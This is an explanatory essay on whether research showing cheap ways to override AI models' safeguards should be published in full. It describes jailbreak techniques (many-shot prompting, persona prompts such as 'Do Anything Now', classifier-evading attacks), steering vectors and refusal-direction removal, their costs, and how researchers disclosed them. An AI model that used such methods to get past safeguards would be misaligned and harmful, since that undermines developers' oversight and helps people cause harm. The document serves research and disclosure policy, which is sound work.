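# Should research showing cheap ways to change an AI model's behaviour be published in full?

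## What a cheap behavioural lever is and what publishing in full means

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a user. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they increasingly carry out whole tasks, such as writing software. The companies that develop them decide how they should behave, including what they should refuse to help with. Researchers keep finding cheap ways to override those decisions, and must then choose how much detail to publish. Publishing in full lets the developer fix the model and lets other scientists check the work, but it can also make it easier for someone to get the model's help in building a weapon or breaking into a computer network.

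### How a developer shapes a model, and where the shaping gives way

A model gets most of its knowledge from a long first round of training, in which it learns to predict text, but this does not make it careful about whom it helps. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, training it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. During fine-tuning, the model learns to act as a helpful assistant and to refuse dangerous requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, describes such protections as "baked into the model parameters". Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up the model.

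Other protections sit outside the model. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, scan the user's messages and the model's replies and block what looks dangerous. Staff can review past conversations and close accounts. For Claude Fable 5, a mid-2026 model, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop harmful use, including all of these.

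Safeguards miss some harmful requests because fine-tuning teaches refusal by example, and no collection of examples covers every way of asking. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they tend to fix failures only after someone has found them. Stricter classifiers help, but they also block some harmless work. Anthropic accepted this when it set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that merely resemble dangerous ones.

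A behavioural lever is an intervention that reliably changes how a model behaves without retraining it from scratch. Most uses are ordinary, such as a school instructing a model to act as a patient maths tutor. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail, and it is universal when it works across many kinds of harmful request.

Persona levers change the character the model acts as. A model trained on human writing can write in many voices, and the helpful assistant is the one its developer made the default. If refusing is part of that character, a model playing a different one may not refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives "Do Anything Now" as its example of a universal jailbreak. Early ChatGPT users could attach this text to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

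Examples in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour, because a model picks up patterns from its context, the text it has available when it answers. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that enough examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests could override safety training. The effect grew with the number of examples, following the same kind of curve as when the model learns harmless tasks. That makes the lever hard to remove, because users rely on the same ability when they show a model a sample of what they want.

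A steering vector changes a model's internal activity while it runs. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, and a direction among those numbers can correspond to a trait. Adding or removing that direction strengthens or weakens the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in three models whose internals its researchers could inspect. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lay towards the assistant's end, and "subversive" and "dramatic" towards the other. A developer can use such a direction to keep a model close to its default character, and someone else can use it to push the model away.

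Finally, a little further training can undo earlier fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the early evidence. One team spent under $200 on computing to reverse the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, which Meta had released in 2023. Another needed roughly a hundred training examples for a comparable result. Even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, so a customer may weaken them by accident.

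### What makes a lever cheap

A behavioural lever is cheap when it requires little money, skill, time or special access. These requirements vary separately, so most people may still be unable to use a lever that takes almost no money.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 if the attacker cares only about cyberattacks, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

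To produce these numbers, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random and ran them against every model. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields (biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks). Sixty-three candidates passed on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price of finding a universal jailbreak depends on what the trials cost and how often one succeeds, so a model on which no candidate passed gets only a lower bound.

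The estimate assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For anyone else, it ranks the models by cost but doesn't give the actual cost, which could be much higher. The testers also didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help a criminal. But their automated grader missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, so the success counts may well be too low. The hundredfold gap between models is more reliable than any single dollar figure.

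Gray Swan, an AI security company, tracks newer models in its regularly updated public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, a 5.7% chance of failing within one attempt on chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance on biological weapons. The chemical weapons figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. These are probabilities per attempt, so they can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, but they show that the leading models' safeguards still fail some of the time.

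An attacker can sometimes use skill in place of money. Timm and colleagues also had one experienced tester put together 500 candidates by hand. On Grok 4.5, 385 of these (77%) were universal, compared with about 6% of the random candidates. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were universal, compared with about 2% of the random ones. An attacker without that experience can sometimes use a jailbreak that someone else has published. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts. A jailbreak published for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

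The time needed varies about as widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which it took five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though the institute still broke every system it tried. Its testers are specialists, so an amateur starting from nothing would probably need longer.

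Those hours go into discovering the technique, though, and a reader of the published result does not have to repeat them. Reusing a prompt can take only the few seconds needed to copy it. Anthropic built this distinction between discovery and reuse into a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Its "ease of weaponization" score measures the effort and skill needed by someone who already has the technique, and its "discoverability" score measures how easily an attacker can get it. A public technique scores the maximum on discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity score even though the model hasn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability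 gains, scope and ease of deployment.

The levers differ most in the access they require. A persona or a set of examples goes into an ordinary prompt, so anyone with an account can try it. Using a steering vector requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means having the weights or working for the company that has them. Further training usually requires the weights too, although *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer sold to customers.

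### Hosted models, open-weight models and who is misbehaving

A developer's ability to repair a model's safeguards also depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change its safeguards for everyone at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company can usually put a fix in place once it learns of a jailbreak. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall or centrally repair downloaded copies, and the person running a copy can leave the classifiers off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safeguards of such models "relatively easy to remove", and according to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

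A model can be both hosted and open-weight. DeepSeek serves V4-Pro from its own machines and also publishes the weights, so a fix on its servers would protect people who use the service but would not change downloaded copies. Someone with an open-weight model can use a published steering vector immediately, but the vector is of no direct use against a hosted model, where an attacker can only send text. A published prompt may work on both.

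People who write about AI risk also distinguish harm a person intends from harm that comes from the system itself. Bengio and colleagues classify intentional harm as malicious use. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and misalignment is a model's propensity to act against human intentions or values. A model that misleads its users unprompted is misbehaving, and will continue to do so whether or not anyone writes a paper about it. Keeping a lever secret makes sense only if there is a person to keep it from. The dispute over publication is therefore about misuse, even when the researchers who found the lever were studying a model's own misbehaviour.

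### What a publication contains

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean anything from a one-line announcement to a folder of working software. A researcher can release or hold back each of these parts separately:

1. The fact that the weakness exists, in a named model or in models generally.
2. The general mechanism, for instance that a model tends to imitate the examples in its context.
3. Measured success rates: how often the lever works, on which models and for which requests.
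4. Example outputs, complete or abridged.
5. The exact prompts.
6. The code that produces the prompts, computes the steering vector or runs the tests.
7. Data or weights, such as the training examples, the finished vector or a modified copy of the model.

Full publication means all of them, or at any rate everything another person would need to reproduce the finding.

Publishing each part helps an attacker to a different degree. Knowing that a weakness exists saves some fruitless searching. Knowing the mechanism saves more, but the attacker still has to build something from it. An exact prompt removes nearly all the skill and time needed, and released weights also remove the expense of retraining. Example outputs carry a separate risk, because a complete answer to a dangerous question may be hazardous to print even if the lever that produced it no longer works. CNAS draws part of this distinction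 in its proposal to grade jailbreaks by "diffusion", which ranks an openly published technique below an openly published prompt.

When a lever is very simple, describing how it works reveals almost as much as publishing the prompts. Anthropic called its 2024 finding "disarmingly simple", and a competent reader given a general description of it can work out most of the rest. But when a lever took months to engineer, a general description may contain almost nothing useful to an attacker.

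Researchers may also keep part of their work private for reasons other than preventing misuse. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and explains its methods, but it withholds the individual test questions because including them in future models' training data would spoil the test.

### What to release, when, and whom to tell first

Deciding which parts to release is separate from deciding when to release them and whom to tell beforehand, but arguments about "responsible" publication often treat these as one decision. One researcher may want to publish every prompt and line of code but be willing to wait a month while a company repairs its model. Another may post a summary right away and never release the prompts. Both could say they had been careful, even though they disagree about what to release and when.

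Anthropic explained its 2024 technique to the public after briefing other AI developers and adding some protections to its own systems. In 2026, FAR.AI published a report by Timm and colleagues with operational details removed. The team had already sent frontier companies an unredacted copy so that the companies could correct errors and improve their defences. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can still request that copy through a form that requires a name, an organisation and an intended use.

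## How authors of well-known findings chose what to release

Researchers who publish a way to change a model's behaviour usually explain what they released, and why, in an ethics or impact statement near the end of the paper. AI companies tend to explain this in the announcement. People write these explanations to defend a decision they have already made, so they are good evidence of how the authors reasoned and weaker evidence that the authors were right. They also come only from people who published, so we can't compare them with the reasoning of teams that kept their findings secret.

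### Many-shot jailbreaking

On 2 April 2024, Anthropic announced that enough examples in a prompt could jailbreak its own models and its competitors'. The company had briefed other AI developers "in advance", though it didn't say how far, and had confidentially shared the details with researchers at universities and rival companies. It then published almost everything, illustrating the technique in the announcement and referring readers to the paper for all the technical details. Later that year it published the paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

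Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted a fix quickly, and its own attempts had shown the problem was hard. It hoped that AI companies would get used to sharing such exploits with each other. It expected someone else to find the technique soon, because it was very simple and researchers had already studied shorter versions. And it judged that the models of the day could not yet cause catastrophic harm, which made 2024 a good time to work on the problem.

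The argument from simplicity holds up well. The method is so easy to rebuild from a description that Anthropic had to choose between publishing and staying silent.

Anthropic's 2024 argument about harm is weaker now, as Anthropic expected when it warned that future models might be more dangerous. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. An attacker who jailbreaks a stronger model therefore starts with more capability and loses less of it. Someone who finds an equally simple technique today would need to check Anthropic's argument again before reusing it.

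Training the model further to refuse such prompts only delayed the problem, since an attacker could add more examples. Limiting the length of prompts would have worked, but users would have lost the benefit of long inputs. Anthropic had more success when it checked and modified prompts before the model received them, which in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Other researchers kept working on the technique, and one team published an improved version in 2025. By November 2026, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) had reported that many-shot prompts had a 0% success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters had blocked the prompts, so the test didn't show whether the model itself would have refused. As in Anthropic's best result two years earlier, the protection was outside the model, so it helps only where the developer runs the filters.

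### Persona levers

In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues found that chatbots playing a malicious character answered questions they would otherwise refuse. The team notified OpenAI and Google in December 2023 and DeepSeek in June 2025, but none of them sent a formal acknowledgement or reply.

How much warning the companies had depends on what counts as publication. The authors write that they left time between their reports and publication. If publication means the February 2026 conference where they presented the paper, OpenAI and Google had more than two years and DeepSeek had about eight months. But the first preprint, a version researchers post online before peer review, dates from December 2023. By that measure, OpenAI and Google had a few weeks at most, and DeepSeek received its report a year and a half after the technique became public. The preprint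 date matters more for safety, because an attacker can use a preprint as easily as a conference paper.

Collu and colleagues also say that they provide "only the minimal prompt snippets necessary for scientific reproducibility". But the paper documents prompts in an appendix and links to a public collection of the team's conversations with the chatbots, which is close to full publication. They defend openness by arguing that secrecy only helps malicious people who might find the weakness themselves. This overlooks the fact that secrecy also keeps the method from people who would never have found it. The authors don't discuss how many of those people there might be.

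The technique still worked after the team notified the companies. It succeeded on 38 of 40 questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, and later on all 40 with GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. The companies did not reply, so nobody outside them knows whether they read the reports or tried to fix the problem. The team also tried an earlier persona technique, published by other researchers in 2023, and the model rejected it every time. Developers may therefore have been blocking particular wordings without fixing the general weakness.

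Some authors say much less about their choice. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, showed that a conversation can change the personality a model expresses. They warned that someone could use this to deceive people who rely on chatbots for mental health support, education or customer service. In the same paragraph, they said they had shared their code for transparency and reproducibility, but they did not explain why those benefits outweighed the danger.

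Ackles and Whitson (2026) faced a different decision in *Blind Compliance*, because they had not written the prompt they studied. They compared a persona prompt that was already popular among hobbyists, line by line, with the tactics of coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. They quoted long passages of the prompt, arguing that this kind of analysis is impossible without the text. They also argued that jailbreaks circulate freely among enthusiasts but get little study elsewhere, so the paper was more likely to help security researchers than to spread the prompt.

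The second argument is convincing for the prompt itself. A forum that discusses it has 37,000 weekly visitors, and the prompt's creator recommends this version only for Claude Opus models older than Opus 5.5. Ackles and Whitson removed the harmful examples, but they also cite the page where the creator posts the full text, so a determined reader can still find them. They don't mention notifying Anthropic in their ethics statement, though Anthropic could find the prompt as easily as they did.

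They also considered a less obvious risk, that connecting jailbreaks with research on coercion might help people write better jailbreaks. Cutting examples from an old prompt does not reduce this risk, because the new information is the explanation of why the prompt works. They published the explanation because they expected defenders to benefit more than attackers.

### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

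Steering vectors raise a different problem because developers use them to study and repair models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) described an automated way to find them for traits such as flattery. The team demonstrated the method on two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family.

Anthropic presented the work mainly as a safety tool. A developer can track these vectors to notice when a model's personality is drifting during a conversation. The same measurements can identify training data likely to give a model a bad trait, including examples in a large set of real conversations that an AI judge had missed. A developer can also use the vectors during training to prevent the trait, with little or no loss of ability in Anthropic's tests.

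VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic released the code as well. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't mention giving Alibaba or Meta prior notice or discuss misuse, even though it showed its team steering models towards "evil" to check that the vectors worked. The company was much more cautious with many-shot jailbreaking. It didn't explain the difference, but much of the reason is probably that using a steering vector generally requires a model's weights, and anyone who has those could already change the model by training it further.

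In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that open-weight chat models largely stop refusing harmful requests when someone removes one direction from their internal activity. Because the most obvious use of this method is to disable a safeguard, they considered whether publishing it would enable new harms. They based their answer on marginal risk, the harm a publication adds beyond what attackers could already do. People already knew that further training could undo a model's refusals. The researchers conceded that the new method "marginally lowers the bar", but argued that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights.

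"Marginally" seems fair for the change in price but may understate the change in skill required. The method takes less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, while the earlier route, further training, cost under $200. The higher price would have stopped few people who could afford $5. But Arditi and colleagues describe their method as simpler than further training, and the drop in skill required could make this possible for more people than the drop in price. They didn't estimate how many.

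They also published because they wanted scientists to agree on how fragile current safeguards are, so that governments could account for this in their policy on open-weight models. Like Anthropic, they thought the risk of misuse was fairly low in 2024 but might soon become significant.

Later researchers built on the work and defended their own releases in similar terms. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) acknowledged that it exposed further weaknesses, but argued that an attacker needs full access to a model's parameters, which "confines the practical attack surface". This requirement doesn't protect open-weight models, because their parameters are public. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) was released with code and acknowledged that the work could be used for both good and bad purposes.

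Telling the developer of an open-weight model in advance can still help with the next model. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends that researchers in this field make their best effort to alert the model's provider or the platform that hosts it. Arditi and colleagues do not mention any such notice in their ethics paragraph.

### The AI Security Institute and ADVERSA

In early 2026, two publications about hosted models took nearly opposite approaches to notifying developers. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated method could find universal jailbreaks against the classifiers protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

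They told both companies at least six weeks before publication. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends 60 to 90 days, but both companies, which already had a working relationship with AISI, reproduced the attack with it and began working on defences before the paper came out. A long notice period is of little use if nobody at the company responds, as when Collu and colleagues waited more than two years without getting a reply.

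Davies and colleagues published the central idea, an outline of the algorithm and their results. They withheld the code, the attack strings that worked against the companies' systems, and details that made the method faster and more reliable. They kept the code back because it would have let attackers skip most of the skilled work. The method took months to develop, but each attack used only $210 to $330 worth of queries.

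AISI also checked whether its omissions made the attack harder to reproduce. The team watched experienced research engineers try to build it from the public paper, and concluded that they would need substantial further research. According to AISI's announcement of 17 February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. The impact statement doesn't give the number of engineers or how long they tried, so this is a rough check. Its result may also go out of date. In *For Research Purpose Only*, a coding agent built working attacks at low cost, and a similar agent might be able to fill in some of what AISI left out.

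Davies and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing anything. The weakness comes from how classifiers generally work, so many developers need to know about it and a single patch won't remove it. Sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. The research also pointed to a better defence, looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. The attack triggers many warnings during development, and AISI could finish only because the companies had exempted its accounts from bans.

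The reason about defence is the strongest, and later events support it. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic still called this attack the strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers. It evaded the company's classifier 92 to 100% of the time on three models, which fits AISI's warning that better classifiers alone would not solve the problem. The result doesn't show whether Anthropic's other monitoring would catch an outsider developing the attack from scratch. Zihan Wang, one of the study's authors, had earlier reproduced the attack and explored defences against it, so Anthropic could study the withheld parts. An independent scientist without that help would struggle to check the results.

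A follow-up in November, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), shares an author with the AISI paper. The researchers found weaknesses in one version of the defence that AISI had recommended, and again withheld the attack strings. They tested only a defence they had built, and argued that companies should learn how it fails before relying on it.

In *ADVERSA* (March 2026), an independent researcher tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with an automated attacker that kept pressing them. The attacker succeeded in four of 15 conversations. The researcher told none of the three companies, because the successful approaches were already well known and "no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The researcher released the testing framework but withheld the exact prompts, reasoning that they could help attackers without doing much for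 research. Other researchers can request the prompts.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would give an attacker something the existing literature does not, the developers would want to see it too, since they train their models against specific examples. Sending it to three companies would have taken almost no effort. Still, four successes add little to what the companies already know about such approaches, so not sending the wording probably did little harm.

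*REPRO* (2026), an October paper on automated testing, offers the attacks that worked to any company whose models its authors tested, but only on request, so a company that misses the paper gets nothing. They withheld the full set of attacks from the public but released the code. As they point out, anyone can use that code to generate new attacks, so withholding the set gives little protection. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, is stricter and lists automation code among the things to keep private.

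### The decisions compared

| Work | Told beforehand | Released | Held back | Main reason for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues, 2023–2026 | OpenAI and Google in the month of the preprint; DeepSeek in June 2025 | Method, prompts, conversations | Little | Secrecy deprives defenders |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, Anthropic, April 2024 | Other AI developers, interval unknown | Full technical paper | No technical details | Others could help fix it and would soon find it |
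| Arditi and colleagues, June 2024 | No mention | Method and results | No mention | Further training already had the same effect |
| Persona vectors, Anthropic, August 2025 | No mention | Paper and code | No mention | Developers can use it to monitor and repair models |
| Davies and colleagues, February 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, at least six weeks ahead | Central idea, outline, results | Code, working attack strings, some details | Defenders need a different kind of monitoring |
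| *ADVERSA*, March 2026 | Nobody | Testing framework and results | Exact prompts, two test objectives | The approaches were already known |
| *REPRO*, October 2026 | Companies can ask for the attacks | Code and starting prompts | Full set of attacks | Helps developers test models |
| Ackles and Whitson, November 2026 | No mention | Long extracts from a public prompt | Harmful examples | The prompt was already circulating |

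Everyone in the table published the general idea, and they differed almost entirely in how they handled prompts, code and advance notice. The two teams that got developers working on a fix before publication were Anthropic, which is itself a developer, and AISI, which tests models for the companies. Several of the 2026 papers withhold attacks, but Sandhan and colleagues released their code that year, so authors have not uniformly become more cautious over time.

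Most of these authors also relied on some version of the claim that attackers already know about the weakness or will soon discover it. They drew very different conclusions from it. Anthropic warned its competitors and published everything, Davies and colleagues published the idea but withheld the code, and the *ADVERSA* author decided there was no need to tell anyone. The claim is difficult to check. AISI came closest when it had engineers try to rebuild its attack, but that test measured how much the missing details would slow down a reader of the paper, not how close attackers already were to finding the method on their own.

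## The arguments for full publication, for withholding and for not doing the work

Supporters of full publication want researchers to release the method, prompts and code, sometimes after warning the developer. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, defended this policy for ordinary software in 2007. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) uses similar reasoning to defend publishing a jailbreak.

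Supporters of withholding would disclose a weakness but keep back whatever makes it easy to exploit. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, took this side in 2001. According to Smith's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Culp called the publication of software flaws "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop arming hackers. AISI and an industry consortium hold a milder version of this view. The consortium's *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* rejects "a default assumption of complete openness".

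The researcher Javier Rando questions the work itself, because he thinks researchers learn so little from most new jailbreaks that they should normally not look for them.

Many authors combine parts of more than one position. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) promises to release its code and models publicly, but not the prompts they generate.

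### The case for full publication

Khorramrouz and colleagues found that moral arguments can persuade models to answer requests they would normally refuse. They published the mechanism along with the instructions that run their system. They accepted that malicious people might use what they published, but called publication "essential" because it both raises awareness and motivates developers to build stronger safeguards.

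The first argument for full publication is that nobody can repair a weakness, or test the repair, from a vague description. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) sent OpenAI its prompt templates and full results before publication, then told everyone else which features of the attack mattered and which models already resisted it. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) offers the public a database of attack features and prompt templates. The researchers had reported the weakness to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, but they still considered open release "essential for defenders".

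Only the developer of a hosted model can repair it, and a researcher can send the details to the developer privately. The need for details therefore supports public release only if other defenders need them too. Some do, including small companies that run open-weight models and academics who design defences that any developer might adopt. A researcher can't write to all of them, because nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded a model.

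Whether open papers give these defenders much help is less clear. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Only eight took a concrete protective step, such as reporting a weakness, limiting access to the material or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Four of the eight were among the 27 papers that released code or prompts, and four were among the 27 that withheld them. If general security advice also counts, the totals rise to 11 open papers and 7 that withheld material. More of the open papers also acknowledged the danger of misuse, 70% compared with 44%.

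The survey covers what the papers contained, not what readers later built from them, but it shows that authors who publish an attack seldom supply a defence. Khorramrouz and colleagues, for example, left defences to future work. The security company Endgame had a stricter rule. Its researchers say in Elastic's *Why we release our security research* that they published a defence with every attack and avoided releasing tools that exploited easy targets. Requiring a defence with every attack makes the claim that publication helps defenders much stronger, but it also prevents publication when nobody has found a defence.

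The claim about pressure comes from the history of software. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* describes how researchers first reported flaws to software companies privately. The companies ignored them, and some threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and the companies called the flaws theoretical. The companies started fixing the flaws only when researchers published everything. Schneier's explanation is that a flaw mostly hurts the company's customers, so the company has little reason to pay for a repair until bad publicity makes the flaw expensive.

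*"Faux" Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that companies respond to the threat of disclosure and its effect on customers. Schneier largely accepts this in his 2007 essay. He calls it a good idea to warn a company privately, but only as long as the company believes the researcher will eventually publish. That leaves him with an argument for being able and willing to publish, which is weaker than an argument for publishing every time.

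There is some evidence that AI companies also neglect private reports. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that messages sent to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May 2026 received no meaningful feedback. The team then wrote to individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and passed the report on. For Google, the team had to use the reporting button inside Gemini. Collu and colleagues had fared no better. But AISI already had contacts at the two companies it warned, and it got both working on defences. If those contacts were the reason, better reporting channels might achieve much of what publicity is supposed to achieve.

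Schneier's economic point may apply even more strongly to AI. A software flaw usually harms people who bought the software and can complain or switch to a competitor. When someone uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, the victims may not be the developer's customers. Publicity still puts pressure on the developer through journalists, governments and large clients, but it doesn't have to include a working prompt. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, embarrasses developers by publishing what it costs to break each model. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard's test is a minimum that any model on the market should pass, because it leaves out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal.

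Supporters of full publication also argue that users and governments have a right to know how weak a safeguard is. Schneier says that secrecy prevents people from judging their own risk, whether they are choosing a product or a political party. Supporters of withholding reply that users and governments need to know how often a safeguard fails and on what, but that very few of them need the prompt that defeats it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that public reports can include overall results, the versions tested, broad types of attack, the scoring method, the uncertainty and cleaned-up examples.

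That reply assumes people will believe a summary, and in June 2026 a summary caused serious trouble. Kahn (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which got the model to find and repair software flaws. It said other public models could do the same.

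Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the unpublished report and concluded that the requests were ordinary defensive work. She got the report from Anthropic, which wanted the ban lifted, though she said the company wasn't paying her. According to Techzine, she was the only outside expert to have read it, and more than a hundred security professionals asked the government to lift the ban. A list of her posts shows that Fable 5 was back by early July. Because the report was secret, other experts couldn't check her reading or the government's. They needed to know what the model had helped with and whether competing models would have helped too. Both facts could have been published without listing the prompts.

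The last claim is that a result nobody can repeat is not science. Elastic notes that machine learning researchers can easily choose flattering examples or tune a model until it does well on one test, and that releasing the code lets others catch this. *All you need to break LLMs* also releases its code, arguing that shared attacks make academic tests of defences more reliable.

Safety precautions reduce how much outsiders can check. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds its private targets and the instructions for exploiting them, and admits that this "limits independent reexecution". Readers can repeat the final calculations on anonymised results, but not the experiment. Khorramrouz and colleagues checked their results themselves because they thought it risky to show outsiders harmful prompts and answers, and acknowledged that this made the evaluation less independent.

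But science needs only someone independent to repeat a result, and that person can do so confidentially. When Anthropic and OpenAI reproduced AISI's attack, they confirmed a flaw in their own products, which they had no motive to exaggerate. They would be less convincing if they reported that their own fixes had worked, so someone outside the companies needs the material as well. How to choose that person is a question about controlled access. Some conferences have rules on what authors must supply.

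### Information hazards and the case for withholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this side. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even if it is already public.

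A finished jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, because its specific details could help someone cause harm. The mechanism behind it may be an idea hazard, which can help someone cause harm even without those details. Withholding the details could therefore make AISI's attack harder to reproduce, but it would have done little to keep others from using Anthropic's many-shot technique, which was almost entirely an idea.

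Attention hazards are a problem for authors who say they are only repeating what is public. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, argues that gathering them in one place helps defenders more than attackers, who would read dozens of papers anyway. That may be true of determined attackers, but Bostrom points out that a malicious person faces an enormous search for the best method, so a good survey could help those who would never read dozens of papers. The survey reduces this risk by describing methods in general terms and leaving out prompts and code.

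*Paper2Skill* (2026) converts published jailbreak papers into reusable tools for testing models. Every method in it was already public, but its authors concede that the conversion may make attacks easier to reproduce and run in batches. They recommend reviewing each item before release and setting conditions on access.

One argument for withholding is that a researcher who withholds a prompt today can still publish it next month, but can't take it back once it is published. However, waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if an attacker uses an unreported weakness in the meantime. For hosted models, warning the developer mostly answers this objection. A repair may also make a published prompt useless, which would make the effects of publication less permanent. Neither warnings nor repairs help with open-weight models, because old copies keep working and remain vulnerable to old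 prompts.

Supporters of withholding also give more weight to the worst realistic harm than to the typical one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a certain prompt would nearly always save defenders a little work but had a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. An author who considered only the usual outcome would publish it, even though publishing would lead to ten deaths on average.

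In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) explains why scientists handle such cases badly. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. Its defenders relied on internal reviews, on colleagues with similar priorities and on the general value of knowledge. Those checks may work for ordinary research, but nobody designed them for rare disasters. Rare disasters also leave little data, so experts must rely on models and can reach very different conclusions.

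The same lack of data weakens the argument. Nobody knows whether the chance in the example is one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the expected harm would be negligible. Secrecy also has a worst case, in which an attacker independently finds a weakness that no defender has prepared for. The argument is strongest when an author can describe a plausible route from the particular prompt to a disaster, and it has almost no force when the method makes a small model rude.

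The third consideration is how much skill misuse requires. *All you need to break LLMs* releases the program that generates attacks but withholds the finished prompts, "since using them requires no technical skill or compute". Running the program takes some skill, which excludes some of the people who would misuse a prompt.

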